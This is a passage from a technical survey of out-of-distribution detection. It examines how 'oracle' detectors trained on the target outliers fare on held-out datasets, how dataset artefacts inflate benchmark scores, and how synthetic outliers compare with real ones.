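Lee and Kang guard against the second problem in their image study by checking their own versions of the baselines against published results. On the one network used in both their study and the OpenOOD benchmark, four methods match the published near-OOD AUROC to within 0.02 points. KL-Matching scores 1.3 to 1.5 points below the published result, which they trace to a difference in the data used to fit it.

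The experiments of Abbas and colleagues also do not separate the effect of training with an outlier class from the effect of making the outliers resemble the target. The four methods without outliers all use a two-class classifier, while the synthetic version and the oracle have a third class and are trained to reject outliers. A classifier trained to reject miscellaneous web text would show how much of the synthetic version's improvement over the floor comes from training with an outlier class alone.

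The image experiments of Katz-Samuels and colleagues suggest what to expect from such a run. If the energy score is the floor and their WOODS method, trained with the target OOD dataset in its mixture, stands in for the oracle, then WOODS trained with web images alone closes 28% of the gap on SVHN and 61% on Places365. These shares are probably a little too high, since a detector trained on labelled target outliers might do better than one that has to find them in a mixture. Even so, training without any knowledge of the target can close a good part of the gap, though how much varies a lot between datasets, so the 84% and 90% for synthetic text can't be credited entirely to how well the text imitates the target.

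### When the floor and the oracle are close

The share becomes useless when there is hardly any gap to close. Suppose a test has 1,000 outliers, of which the floor method accepts 20 and the oracle 10. A method that accepts 13 closes 70% of the gap and one that accepts 8 closes 120%. But if a detector accepts 10 outliers on average, the count typically varies by about three from one test set to the next. Most of the difference between 70% and 120% could be luck. On ToxiGen, by contrast, the gap is 78.5 points wide, and the same kind of chance variation leaves the 90% uncertain by only about three points either way. (Retraining the classifier would add some variation of its own.)

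If the oracle is worse than the floor, as the linear oracle in the plane was, the denominator is negative, so every method that beats the floor gets a negative share, as if it had done worse than the floor. The share makes sense only when the oracle is clearly better than the floor, and it is safest to print the three scores next to it so that readers can check.

### Cells in which synthetic outliers beat the oracle

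With BeaverTails as ID data and GSM8K as outliers, the detector trained on synthetic problems has an FPR95 of 0.00%, and the oracle, trained on real ones, has 0.23%. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the two detectors disagree on only three at their thresholds. If they were equally good and each disagreement were a coin toss, all three would favour the same detector one time in four. By the usual 95% bound, a perfect score on 1,319 problems is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.23%, the same as the oracle's figure. This result therefore doesn't suggest that synthetic problems are better training data than real ones.

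FPR95 also doesn't show differences that would matter in a system that acts on the most probable of the three classes. Under that rule, each version assigns at least 1,305 of the GSM8K problems and at least 469 of MBPP's 500 test tasks to the outlier class. Up to 14 GSM8K problems therefore end up in an ordinary class, while the 95% threshold lets through at most three. Unlike predicted labels, a threshold set on ID data can correct for a classifier that predicts the outlier class too rarely.

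On MBPP, the synthetic version classifies 93.50% of ID inputs correctly and the oracle only 86.30%. This reversal is in ID accuracy, not outlier detection, and is too large to attribute to a few test items. The likely cause is the oracle's small training set, since only 374 real programming tasks are available, while Llama 3 can generate as many as needed. The oracle had the most relevant outliers possible but very few of them, so comparing the quality of real and synthetic outliers would require equal numbers of each.

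This cell also shows why a study should report ID accuracy next to the oracle's detection score. A classifier could reject every programming task and still filter toxicity badly. An oracle that loses seven points of accuracy isn't an upper bound for the complete system, even if no detector can achieve a lower FPR95.

Synthetic outliers also beat the oracle in some of Abbas and colleagues' comparisons with smaller detector models. The Bayes ceiling is the same for detectors of any size, so a small oracle that clearly loses was below it. The result may still help someone who has to run a small filter, because it suggests generated data can be a good choice at that size.

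Each of the eight main comparisons tests an oracle only on outliers from the dataset it was trained on. For example, the GSM8K oracle is tested on GSM8K problems, and the SST-2 oracle on film reviews. The ideal row therefore contains scores from eight separate specialized oracles.

### An oracle that knows only the names

Image studies sometimes give the oracle much less information about the outliers. In *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a language model proposes names of classes that might be outliers. A model that relates images to text compares each test image with the names of the ID classes and the proposed names, and an image counts as an outlier if it fits the proposed names better. The oracle, reported in a row called "Ground Truth", uses the true class names of the target OOD dataset instead of the proposed names.

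Averaged over four ID datasets, FPR95 on Places, a dataset of scenes, is 0.17% with the proposed names and 0.12% with the true names. On pictures of textures, it is 0.64% with the proposed names and 0.17% with the true names. Most of the difference on textures comes from a single ID dataset, where FPR95 is 2.45% with the proposed names and 0.59% with the true names. The comparison has no results for the true names on the other two OOD datasets, iNaturalist and SUN.

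In one case, on Places, the proposed names do slightly better than the true ones, with an error rate of 0.06% against 0.07%. That is a difference of one picture in ten thousand, but even a large reversal would not be a paradox. The detector given the true class names uses an unchanged image model and was not trained on pictures from the target OOD dataset, so it isn't an oracle detector in the sense of the likelihood ratio. The image model may associate a class's pictures more strongly with a phrase other than the true name, and a made-up list could contain such a phrase. The row shows roughly how much guessing the names correctly could improve the results. With error rates this low, the possible gain is very small, and a harder test would be needed to tell good guesses from mediocre ones.

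A table row for real outliers may not use outliers from the target distribution. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) compares synthetic outliers for CIFAR-100 with 300,000 real images, but those images are auxiliary outliers. The synthetic outliers give a better FPR95 (40.31% against 54.32%) and a slightly worse AUROC (90.15% against 91.34%). The better FPR95 shows an improvement over another method that lacks the target data, not over an oracle.

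### A classifier with 112 labelled test samples

In scientific computing, Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025) use a very different informed baseline. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* is about when to trust a neural network that predicts physical quantities, such as fluid flow or the humidity twelve hours ahead. An unusual input does no harm if the prediction is still accurate, so they judge a detector by whether it flags predictions with large errors, defined as errors above the 95th percentile of those on a sample of training data.

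Their own method trains a diffusion model, a type of generative model, on pairs of inputs and correct outputs. For a new input, it estimates how likely the input and the network's prediction are as a pair. It flags the prediction if the log-likelihood is more than 1.5 standard deviations below the median for a few training examples. The method requires no samples from the test distribution.

The informed baseline does require them. Raonić and colleagues draw 112 test samples, work out the network's error on each from the true solution, and label the errors as large or small. They train a classifier on 90 of the samples, keep 22 for validation, and let the classifier judge the remaining test data. Where a test covers several datasets, the 112 samples come from only half of them. The two approaches have the following accuracies:

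| Task | Likelihood method | Classifier with 112 test samples |
|---|---|---|
| Wave equation | 85.5% | 54.5% |
| Fluid flow, one training dataset | 99.4% | 60.3% |
| Fluid flow, mixed training datasets | 94.7% | 42.4% |
| Humidity forecast | 95.6% | 74.1% |
| Brain tumour outlines | 74.3% | 70.9% |

Raonić and colleagues report averages of 89.9% for their likelihood method and 61.7% for the classifier. The classifier's five figures average 60.4%, which doesn't change the outcome. They call the comparison unfair because the classifier needs true solutions from the test distribution and their method doesn't. On this view, the baseline lost despite its advantage, which should count in favour of the likelihood method.

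But the classifier was also at a disadvantage, because its 90 training samples are whole physical fields with thousands of values each, and a network can't learn much about such inputs from so few examples. The diffusion model could learn from the same kind of data as the prediction network, which had about 1,000 training examples for the wave equation and nearly three million for the mixed fluid flows. The disadvantage is clearest on the wave equation, which has a single test distribution. There the classifier trains on samples from the same distribution it is tested on, as an oracle would, but still does little better than chance. On the mixed flows, where half of the test datasets were new to it, it does worse than chance.

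This makes the baseline a poor ceiling, and Raonić and colleagues don't present it as one. Using it as a ceiling would give an absurd figure for the share of the gap closed. The likelihood method has the highest average in the table, 89.9%, and the best of the other methods that need no test samples averages 88.6%. With accuracy in place of FPR95, and the signs reversed because higher is better, the likelihood method would close (89.9 − 88.6) / (61.7 − 88.6), or minus 5%, of the gap.

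A few labelled test samples can be valuable if the model that uses them is simple enough. In another experiment, Raonić and colleagues use about 64 of them to fit a scaled and shifted exponential that converts the likelihood into an estimate of the prediction error. The curve needs only a few adjustable parameters because the diffusion model already supplies the likelihood, and it predicts the errors well. How well an informed baseline can perform depends at least as much on where it uses its information as on how much it has.

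### Tuning the rivals on the test set

In the studies so far, the informed detector is a reference for the proposed method. Lee and Kang instead give the inside information to the proposed method's rivals. Four of their baselines have a constant that the original papers set by a rule:

- ReAct needs a percentile above which to clip activations. Lee and Kang try eight values from 80 to 99.99.
- KNN scores an input by its distance to the k-th nearest training example, with k between 1 and 1,000.
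- ViM splits the network's features into a main part and a remainder, and needs the number of dimensions in the main part, from 16 to 1,024.
- GEN uses a generalised form of entropy with an exponent between 0.01 and 1.

For each network, Lee and Kang choose the value that works best on the same test sets they use for evaluation. They call it an oracle value, but this is only oracle tuning. They argue that a baseline that loses even with this help would lose under any protocol.

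The argument is sound within limits. No other constant on the same list could give the baseline a higher score on the measure used to choose it. A constant outside the list might, and so might a separate constant for each test set, since each network uses one constant for all of them. With those exceptions, the tuned score is an upper bound for one method with one adjustable constant. A fully trained oracle could score far higher, as whole networks did against the tuned Mahalanobis method on OpenImages.

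The same precaution would improve the floor score in the experiments of Abbas and colleagues. ReAct is the best method without outliers on both SST-2 and ToxiGen, and its clipping percentile is one of the constants that Lee and Kang tune. If choosing the percentile on SST-2 itself lowered ReAct's FPR95 from 64% to 50%, the synthetic version's share of the gap would fall from 84% to 80%. ReAct's FPR95 would have to drop to about 20% before the share fell to one half, so the advantage of synthetic outliers on SST-2 doesn't depend on leaving ReAct untuned.

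## How oracle detectors fare on outliers they were not trained on

The GSM8K oracle of Abbas and colleagues rejects nearly every mathematics problem, but its score doesn't show whether it would also reject a recipe or a legal contract. A held-out-dataset test checks this by using outliers from a dataset the detector was not trained on. Oracles usually lose much of their advantage in such tests, and some do worse than detectors trained without outliers.

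### Adding a third dataset

Shafaei and colleagues designed an early test of this kind, called OD-test. Suppose the ID data are handwritten digits. The detector first learns what it can from the digits alone, for example by training a digit classifier. It then uses one set of outliers, such as pictures of clothing, to set any remaining parameters. A softmax detector only has a threshold left to set, while a binary classifier learns its whole network at this stage. Finally, the detector must separate new digits from a third dataset, such as printed letters. The test has equal numbers of both, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

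They repeated this for every suitable triplet from seven image datasets and two kinds of random noise, 308 triplets in all. When the test outliers were also pictures of clothing, the binary classifier was an oracle, and its accuracy was close to 100%. On a third dataset its accuracy averaged 68% with either of the two network designs they tried. That is better than guessing, so the classifier did learn something general. Detectors with more adjustable parameters generally lost more accuracy when the test outliers came from a third dataset. None of the other detectors did very well either. ODIN, the best method on larger images, averaged below 80%.

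The size of the drop is hard to interpret because accuracy depends on a threshold. A detector could rank letters and digits correctly and still misclassify them because the threshold that suited clothing doesn't suit letters. The two averages also cover different combinations of datasets (46 pairs and 308 triplets). Lee and Kang avoid both problems by measuring AUROC and testing the two versions of each detector on the same images.

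### The same test images, different training outliers

An image classifier turns each picture into a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, called features, before it assigns a class. Lee and Kang leave the classifier unchanged and train small detectors on its features. They use 11 public networks for ImageNet, and for CIFAR-100 they train six architectures three times each.

The ID validation images and each OOD dataset are split in half. When Textures is the target OOD dataset, one version of the detector trains on the first half of the ID images and the first half of Textures, which makes it an oracle for Textures. The other version trains on the same ID images and the first halves of all the other OOD datasets (four for ImageNet, five for CIFAR-100). Both versions then have to separate the second half of the ID images from the second half of Textures, so they differ only in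 which outliers they trained on. Each OOD dataset is used as the target in turn, and the inflation is the average difference in AUROC between the two versions.

As a reference, Lee and Kang use a score of their own, VarRatio, which involves no outliers and no adjustable constant. It compares an input's distance to the nearest class centre with the variance of its distances to all class centres. A typical ID image is close to one centre and far from most others, so the distance is small and the variance large. These are the AUROCs, averaged over networks and target datasets:

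| What the detector learns from outliers | ImageNet, familiar dataset | ImageNet, held-out dataset | CIFAR-100, familiar dataset | CIFAR-100, held-out dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.13% | 89.13% | 80.84% | 80.84% |
| Weights for 13 summary numbers | 92.09% | 90.15% | 85.23% | 80.42% |
| A small network on the 13 numbers | 93.37% | 89.84% | 87.62% | 79.77% |
| Weights for all features (linear fit) | 98.91% | 91.65% | 94.51% | 74.70% |
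| A small network on all features | 99.08% | 91.41% | 94.21% | 74.54% |

On ImageNet, the linear fit on all features beats VarRatio by almost ten points when it is trained on outliers from the target dataset. When it is trained on other outliers instead, the gain shrinks to 2.5 points. This smaller gain is real, since the fit still beats VarRatio on all 11 networks. On CIFAR-100, the same change turns a gain of nearly 14 points into a loss of six, so a user would have done better without training on any outliers.

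The gap between familiar and held-out datasets is larger at a fixed threshold. On ImageNet, the linear fit accepts 4.98% of outliers from familiar datasets and 35.32% from held-out ones, as measured by FPR95. On CIFAR-100, the rate rises from 26.20% to 79.84%. VarRatio's FPR95 is 41.70% on ImageNet and 72.72% on CIFAR-100, so, as with AUROC, training on other outliers helps on ImageNet but hurts on CIFAR-100.

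On ImageNet, the linear fit's inflation is positive for all five targets, so the result does not come from any single dataset. The inflation ranges from 2.8 points for OpenImage-O to 15.1 for SSB-hard, a near-OOD dataset and the closest of the five to ImageNet.

### From one training dataset to several

The held-out detectors in the table had an advantage that an ordinary oracle lacks, because they trained on four or five different OOD datasets. An oracle trains on one. Lee and Kang also varied this number, using a linear detector that reads an image's distances to all the class centres. On familiar datasets it reaches 98.44% for ImageNet and 92.95% for CIFAR-100. On held-out datasets it has these AUROCs:

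| OOD datasets in training | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.80% | 67.02% |
| 2 | 87.90% | 70.56% |
| 3 | 89.34% | 72.93% |
| 4 | 90.11% | 74.59% |
| 5 | – | 76.12% |

The top row describes a normal oracle on unfamiliar outliers. On ImageNet, it scores 4.3 points below VarRatio's 89.13%, and the detector needs three OOD datasets to match VarRatio. On CIFAR-100, it scores almost 14 points below VarRatio, and five datasets are not enough to match it. Scores in both columns are still rising in the last row, so more datasets would probably help further, but two benchmarks with five or six OOD datasets can't show where the improvement would end.

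### Hiding which class is near

Ordinary overfitting, in which a detector with many weights fits accidents of its training sample, seems an unlikely explanation. All the scores on familiar datasets come from new images, and the number of weights matters little. Lee and Kang gave the 13 summary numbers to a series of networks with up to 540,000 parameters. Compared with the linear version, which has 13 weights, the largest network gained 1.3 points on familiar datasets and lost 0.3 on held-out ones.

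It matters much more whether the detector has information about which class an input is close to. The 13 summary numbers, which include the energy score, the distance to the nearest class centre and the gap between the two highest outputs, don't identify the class, but 13 random combinations of the features do carry information about it. A detector that uses these combinations has an inflation of 10.9 points on ImageNet, against 1.9 for one that uses the summary numbers, even though both have 13 weights.

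A second control changes only the order of the detector's inputs. For each ImageNet picture, Lee and Kang calculate 1,000 distances, one per class centre. One detector gets them in a fixed order, so a given position always holds the distance to the same class, such as daisy. The other gets the same numbers sorted by size, so the first number is always the distance to the nearest class. Suppose the training outliers are plants and many of them land near daisies. The first detector can learn to flag anything slightly too close to the daisy centre, which helps it detect other plants but not photographs of fabric. The second can only learn general patterns, such as an unusually large distance to the nearest class.

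With the distances in a fixed order, the inflation is 8.3 points on ImageNet and 16.8 on CIFAR-100. Sorting the distances reduces it to 3.1 and 6.8, and it falls in all 17 networks. Since the two detectors use the same distances and are fitted the same way, the difference must come from the information about which distance belongs to which class.

On held-out datasets, sorting the distances raises the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 76.1% to 80.0% but lowers it on ImageNet from 90.1% to 88.9%. With sorted distances, training on real outliers brings no gain over VarRatio on either benchmark. The information that lets a detector recognise a dataset apparently also made real outliers useful on ImageNet, so sorting can't remove it without losing some of that benefit.

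### A length and an angle

For linear detectors, Lee and Kang derive a formula for the inflation from where the datasets lie in feature space:

d′(familiar) − d′(held out) = ‖Δ‖ × (1 − cos θ)

- d′ is the distance between the average score of the ID inputs and that of the outliers, in standard deviations. If the scores are Gaussian with equal spread, the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), with Φ as before.
- Δ is the arrow from the average ID input to the average outlier of the target dataset. ‖Δ‖ is its length, measured after rescaling the features so that the data spread equally in all directions.
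- θ is the angle between Δ and the average arrow to the other OOD datasets, with larger datasets counting for more.

A linear detector ranks inputs by their position along one direction. If it is trained on the target dataset, the best direction is that of Δ, and the separation d′ is the full length ‖Δ‖. If it is trained on the other datasets, it uses the direction of their average displacement, and the separation is only ‖Δ‖ × cos θ. The formula is the first separation minus the second.

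Suppose Δ has a length of 3. The detector's AUROC on the outliers it was trained on is then Φ(3/√2), or 98.3%. If the angle to the other datasets is 60 degrees, the cosine is one half, so d′ on held-out outliers is 1.5 and the AUROC is 85.6%. At 90 degrees, d′ is 0 and the AUROC is 50%, as for the two groups of outliers in the plane.

The formula explains why two detectors with 13 weights can have such different inflation. On ImageNet, the arrow for the 13 summary numbers has an average length of 1.61 and a cosine of 0.89, which gives a predicted inflation of about 0.18 on the d′ scale, against a measured 0.17. The arrow for the 13 random combinations is a third as long (0.55), but its cosine is 0.40, so the predicted inflation is higher, at about 0.33, against a measured 0.41. Across 274 combinations of a network and a set of inputs, the predicted and measured inflations have a rank correlation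 of 0.97. The angles also fit the poorer results on CIFAR-100. With all class distances in their fixed order, the average cosine is 0.44 for ImageNet and 0.32 for CIFAR-100, so the CIFAR-100 outlier datasets have less in common with each other.

Calculating Δ requires examples from the target dataset. Researchers can therefore use the formula to work out how much a score on one of their own datasets depends on familiarity, without running the held-out test. It can't predict the detector's performance on outliers nobody has collected yet, because their angle is unknown.

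### Tuning a single constant

Lee and Kang found one use of real outliers with practically no inflation. Some detectors take the distance to the nearest class and subtract the variance of the class distances times a multiplier. Researchers usually choose the multiplier on one validation dataset and keep it for all the tests, which gave an inflation of −0.02 points on ImageNet and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. When Lee and Kang tuned it on each target dataset separately, which is oracle tuning, the inflation was 0.5 and 1.5 points, respectively.

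The two validation datasets, OpenImage-O for ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR-100, are also among the test datasets, so the constant was chosen partly with the target data. This overlap would tend to inflate the scores, but there was hardly any inflation, so it doesn't weaken the result much. But tuning the constant on validation datasets doesn't improve detection much. The tuned score has an AUROC of 89.40% on ImageNet and 80.74% on CIFAR-100, within 0.3 points of VarRatio, which has no constant to tune.

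Lee and Kang acknowledge several limits to their study. Every detector they fitted was either linear or a single type of small network, and other methods might divide the gain differently. They could train their CIFAR-100 networks several times to see how much chance affects the results, but had only one copy of each ImageNet network. The formula for inflation assumes a linear score and the same spread for ID data and outliers, and the measured inflation ranged from three quarters to five thirds of the predicted value. The study also covers only two benchmarks.

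Another limitation is that all these detectors sit on top of a classifier that never trained on outliers, whereas a full oracle may adjust the whole network. There is less evidence on whole networks, but it agrees. The binary classifier of Shafaei and colleagues is one example. Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained a classifier on OpenImages that was almost perfect on that dataset but reached only 61% on CIFAR-10.

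### When one class of anomalies hides the others

Averages over whole datasets can hide what happens to particular kinds of outliers. In *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) added a single class of real anomalies to a detector's training data and measured the effect on each of the other classes separately. They started with Deep SVDD, which trains a network on ID data alone to map inputs close to a fixed point. An input's distance from that point is its anomaly score. A variant called Deep SAD also trains on some labelled anomalies and learns to push them away from the point.

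In one experiment, the ID data were 6,000 pictures of tops from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and the labelled anomalies were 600 pictures from another class. Ye and colleagues set every threshold so that it flags 5% of new tops. The recall, meaning the share of outliers that the detector flags, was as follows:

| Test outliers | No anomalies in training | Shirts in training | Sneakers in training | Half shirts, half sneakers |
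|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirts | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
| Pullovers | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Sneakers | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |
| Sandals | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
| Boots | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Bags | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |

Training on shirts makes the detector much better at finding shirts and pullovers, but it then misses most boots, which it found easily when trained without any anomalies. Training on sneakers raises recall for all footwear and for bags, and recall for the other classes stays about the same.

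The same pattern appeared in recordings of radio signals in a mobile network, where the anomalies are different kinds of attack. After training on one narrowband attack, the detector caught over 90% of both narrowband types, up from almost none, but its recall on the two wideband attacks fell from 99% to 38% and 50%. Training on a wideband attack instead didn't reduce recall, but it didn't improve recall on narrowband attacks much.

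Ye and colleagues conclude that the damage depends on how similar the training anomalies are to the ID data. Shirts look like tops, and the narrowband attack looks like normal traffic. To separate such similar inputs, the network has to change its scoring considerably, and training does not reward it for keeping boots far from tops in the process. Sneakers are already far from tops, so pushing them further away requires only a small change.

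The rule has exceptions. The hypersphere classifier, a different detector, dropped from 32% to 11% on trousers after training on sneakers, even though sneakers look nothing like tops. Detectors that score an image by how badly a network reconstructs it dropped less on boots after training on shirts, from 98% to 90%, but they lost at least 35 points on the wideband attacks. Training on a mix of two anomaly classes removed most of the losses, but not the one on trousers, which resemble neither shirts nor sneakers.

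If this carries over to larger images and to text, a near-OOD oracle, such as one for the two BeaverTails sets, would be risky to reuse on other outliers. Training on outliers that resemble the ID data is the training most likely to make a detector worse at catching every other kind.

### A detector that looks for blue

It is usually hard to see what an oracle has learned instead of the intended distinction. In *Reimagining Anomalies*, Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024) set up a case where it is visible, using images of handwritten digits in seven colours. Red digits count as ID data, as does the digit one in any colour. Every other combination, such as a green seven, is an anomaly.

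A binary classifier trained to separate the ID data from blue anomalies alone had an AUROC of 75% on anomalies of all colours. The same kind of classifier reached 98% when its training outliers were handwritten letters in all seven colours, which is a form of Outlier Exposure. If blue digits make up a sixth of the test anomalies and the first classifier ranks them perfectly, its average AUROC on the other five colours is about 70%.

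To find out what the classifier responds to, Liznerski and colleagues trained a generator that changes an anomaly as little as possible until the detector accepts it as normal. For the classifier trained on letters, the generator turns an anomalous digit red or into a one, as hoped. For the classifier trained on blue anomalies, this works only for a blue zero, and only roughly. A cyan five or a yellow eight doesn't turn into anything that looks like ID data, probably because the classifier treats blue as the mark of an anomaly and hasn't clearly learned what makes a yellow eight anomalous. This evidence consists of a few example pictures, but it fits the drop in AUROC.

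In this experiment, the real anomalies were more relevant than the letters, since they came from the same source as the test anomalies. The letters were still better training data because they covered all the colours.

### Traces of how a dataset was made

Besides visible properties such as colour, an oracle can rely on less obvious traces of how the images were prepared, as the mismatched resizing methods in Bitterwolf and colleagues' data showed.

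Neural networks are very good at recognising which dataset an image comes from. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a network to identify the source of an image, using a million images from each of three large web collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. All three are meant to be broad and varied, yet the network was right on 84.7% of new images, compared with 33% for guessing. A tiny network with 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) reports 82.0% for the same collections. When Liu and He split a single collection at random into several "datasets", the network could only memorise which images belonged to which dataset, so its success on the real collections must come from actual differences between them.

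Liu and He think that some of these differences concern content, because what the network learned also helped somewhat in recognising objects. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, disagree and attribute most of the network's success to resizing. The original images in the three collections typically differ in size, so resizing them to a common size leaves different traces. They point out that human experts got only 45.4% right on the same task, which would be surprising if the task mainly required understanding the pictures.

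They support this with three experiments:

- They made 1,000 artificial textures of 100 × 100 pixels, without any recognisable content, and gave them to the trained networks. Depending on the network, between 746 and 831 were assigned to DataComp, the collection in which images of this size are most common.
- They shrank every image to 112 × 112 pixels before enlarging it to the usual 224 × 224, which blurs the traces of the original size. Accuracy fell from about 85% to between 68% and 72%.
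- They shrank each image, enlarged it again and kept only the difference from the original. Networks trained on these difference images named the source correctly 88% to 89% of the time, more often than with the images themselves.

The textures are the most convincing of the three, since they contain only traces of size. The difference images still show outlines of objects, and shrinking to 112 pixels removes real detail along with the traces. Accuracy after the extra shrinking is also still twice chance. Resizing is clearly one cue, but the experiments don't rule out others. Saleknia and Sabokrou cite work by Ramos and colleagues showing that image networks also record JPEG compression and the camera model.

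This disagreement matters little for an oracle detector, because a preference for certain subjects and traces of certain software both identify the dataset, and other kinds of outliers may have neither.

The standard benchmarks for OOD detection have had this problem. For years, many studies with CIFAR as ID data used shrunken images from ImageNet and LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, as outliers. *Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019) describes a detector for CIFAR-10 that models only individual pixel values, using three Gaussians. It can't recognise objects, yet its average precision, a ranking metric on which 100% is perfect, was 99.77% on the shrunken LSUN images. It was only 58.06% on patches cropped from LSUN photographs. *CSI* (2020) attributes the ease of detecting the shrunken images to faulty image processing, which had left visible noise in them. With a correct resizing function,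 simple statistics no longer revealed the outliers.

*Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) compares several methods of shrinking the same LSUN photographs and finds that the choice of method greatly affects how well leading detectors do. Nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies single pixels and leaves jagged edges, gave unusually low error rates. These detectors were not trained on LSUN, and an oracle that was would have even more opportunity to learn the jagged edges.

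Artefacts can also make a held-out-dataset test too easy. If faulty software shrank the images in both LSUN and ImageNet, an oracle trained on one could do well on the other by detecting the same noise, without learning anything about scenes or objects. In Lee and Kang's CIFAR-100 test, several OOD datasets also consist of larger pictures shrunk to 32 pixels, while the CIFAR images were that size from the start. This difference may have helped the held-out detectors, so they could perform even worse on unrelated outliers.

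Text has equivalents, such as the fixed answer format of GSM8K. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained detectors of malicious prompts on a mixture of 18 datasets. Their AUROC was 99.6% on new prompts from datasets seen in training but 91.2% on datasets left out of training. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Many of the 18 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognising the dataset is often enough to classify the prompt correctly.

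## When synthetic outliers match or beat real ones

If oracles learn a lot about which dataset their training outliers came from, synthetic outliers, which come from no existing dataset, might be better training data. Several studies report that synthetic outliers match or beat real ones. Whether these results undermine the oracle as an upper bound depends on which real outliers and test data the studies used.

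### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The most common claim is that synthetic outliers beat auxiliary outliers. To test it, one would train the same detector on equal numbers of each and compare the two versions on OOD datasets that neither was trained on. This comparison does not test the oracle, which is trained on the target OOD dataset.

A much stronger claim is that training on synthetic outliers beats training on the target's own outliers when both detectors are tested on that target. The detector trained on the target's outliers is the oracle, and the synthetic version must beat it by more than the usual variation between training runs and test samples. Only this result contradicts the oracle's role as a ceiling, because it means the oracle was below the Bayes ceiling. Abbas and colleagues found such reversals with small detector models.

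Another possible claim is that synthetic outliers beat the target's own outliers on other datasets. The test is to train an oracle for one dataset and a second detector on synthetic outliers, then compare both on a different dataset. If the detector trained on synthetic outliers wins, that is a good reason to prefer it in deployment, but the oracle's score is a bound only for its own dataset. In a similar comparison by Liznerski and colleagues, coloured letters beat real blue digits, although the letters were also real.

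In the plane, a detector trained on synthetic outliers can do worse than the oracle on the target outliers but better on others. If a generator shifts its outliers by the same distance as A but in random directions, a flexible detector trained on them learns to use distance from the origin as its score. Compared with the oracle for A, it does 3.6 points worse on A and almost 45 points better on B.

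Synthetic outliers can beat an oracle on its own dataset only if something limits the oracle, such as a lack of examples. In the version with 1,000 coordinates, an oracle with 100 real examples reached only about 93%, because random errors tilted its line by about 46 degrees. A generator can supply as many examples as needed, so it could match this oracle even if its outliers were shifted in a direction 46 degrees away from the real one. With 10,000 real examples, the oracle's tilt is only about 6 degrees, and synthetic outliers would have to be far more accurate to match it.

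### Five ways to make an outlier

*VOS* (2022) fits a Gaussian to the features of each ID class and draws synthetic outliers from its low-density regions. The network's last layer then processes these points as if they were the features of real inputs. This avoids having to collect real outliers and check them for overlap with the ID data.

Training with these outliers uses the energy score, which a small extra network turns into a probability that the input is in-distribution. The network learns with a binary classification loss, and a weight sets how much this loss counts relative to the ordinary classification loss. Two later methods, Dream-OOD and NCIS, keep the binary loss but change where the outliers come from.

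Dream-OOD, by Du, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dream the Impossible*, produces actual pictures. It uses Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text and represents a word such as "hen" as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Nobody can describe every unfamiliar object in words, so Dream-OOD looks for unfamiliar embeddings instead:

1. It trains an image classifier whose features for each picture lie close to the embedding of the class name, so that photographs of hens end up near "hen".
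2. It picks training images at the edge of the ID data, meaning those whose features are far from their k-th nearest neighbour.
3. It adds random noise to the features of such an image several times and keeps the result that is furthest from the ID data.
4. It gives this result to Stable Diffusion in place of the class name, and the model draws a picture of it.

*Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila, 2024) introduces a refinement called NCIS. The paper points out that the classifier's features need not correspond to the same image content in Stable Diffusion, so an embedding that is an outlier for the classifier may still produce an ordinary hen. For each training image, NCIS therefore starts from the embedding of the class name and adjusts it in three small steps so that Stable Diffusion can reproduce the image better. An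 invertible network then reshapes the embeddings of each class so that some coordinates are nearly constant within the class. NCIS fits a Gaussian to the reshaped embeddings, draws a point from a low-density region, runs the network backwards to get an embedding, and uses Stable Diffusion to generate an image from it. The resulting outliers include a boot with a leopard print and a green clay hamster.

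*Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents ATOL, a method that assumes some generated outliers will show ID objects. ATOL sets up an artificial detection task with two kinds of generated images. One kind comes from a few compact regions of the generator's input space, one per class, and serves as ID data. The other comes from the space outside these regions and serves as outliers. ATOL adjusts the generator so that distances between its inputs carry over to the images, which keeps the two kinds apart. The classifier learns to separate the two kinds and to give the artificial ID images the same features as real ID images. As a result, the artificial outliers end up away from the real ID data too, even if they show ID objects.

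Street scenes need a different approach because unfamiliar objects appear next to familiar ones in the same picture. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze et al., 2026) presents a method called SynOE-OD. ChatGPT supplied 90 classes of objects that are unusual in a street, from alligators to vacuum cleaners. Stable Diffusion paints one of these objects over a car or another ID object, or onto an empty stretch of road. Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects matching a text description, then checks the result. If it finds the new object, it draws a tight box around it. If Stable Diffusion has only painted another car, SynOE-OD restores the original picture and label, and if there is no object at all, SynOE-OD deletes the box. An object detector then trains on the edited scenes with one extra class for all unfamiliar objects.

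### Scores against auxiliary outliers

Du et al. and Zheng et al. both compare their methods with Outlier Exposure or similar training that uses real images as auxiliary outliers. The figures below are averages over several OOD datasets, with ID inputs as the positive class. DCGAN and BigGAN are image generators, and BigGAN is the more capable of the two.

| Synthetic outliers | ID data | FPR95, synthetic | FPR95, real | AUROC, synthetic | AUROC, real |
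|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | CIFAR-100 | 74.0% | 54.3% | 79.5% | 91.3% |
| Dream-OOD | CIFAR-100 | 40.3% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 91.3% |
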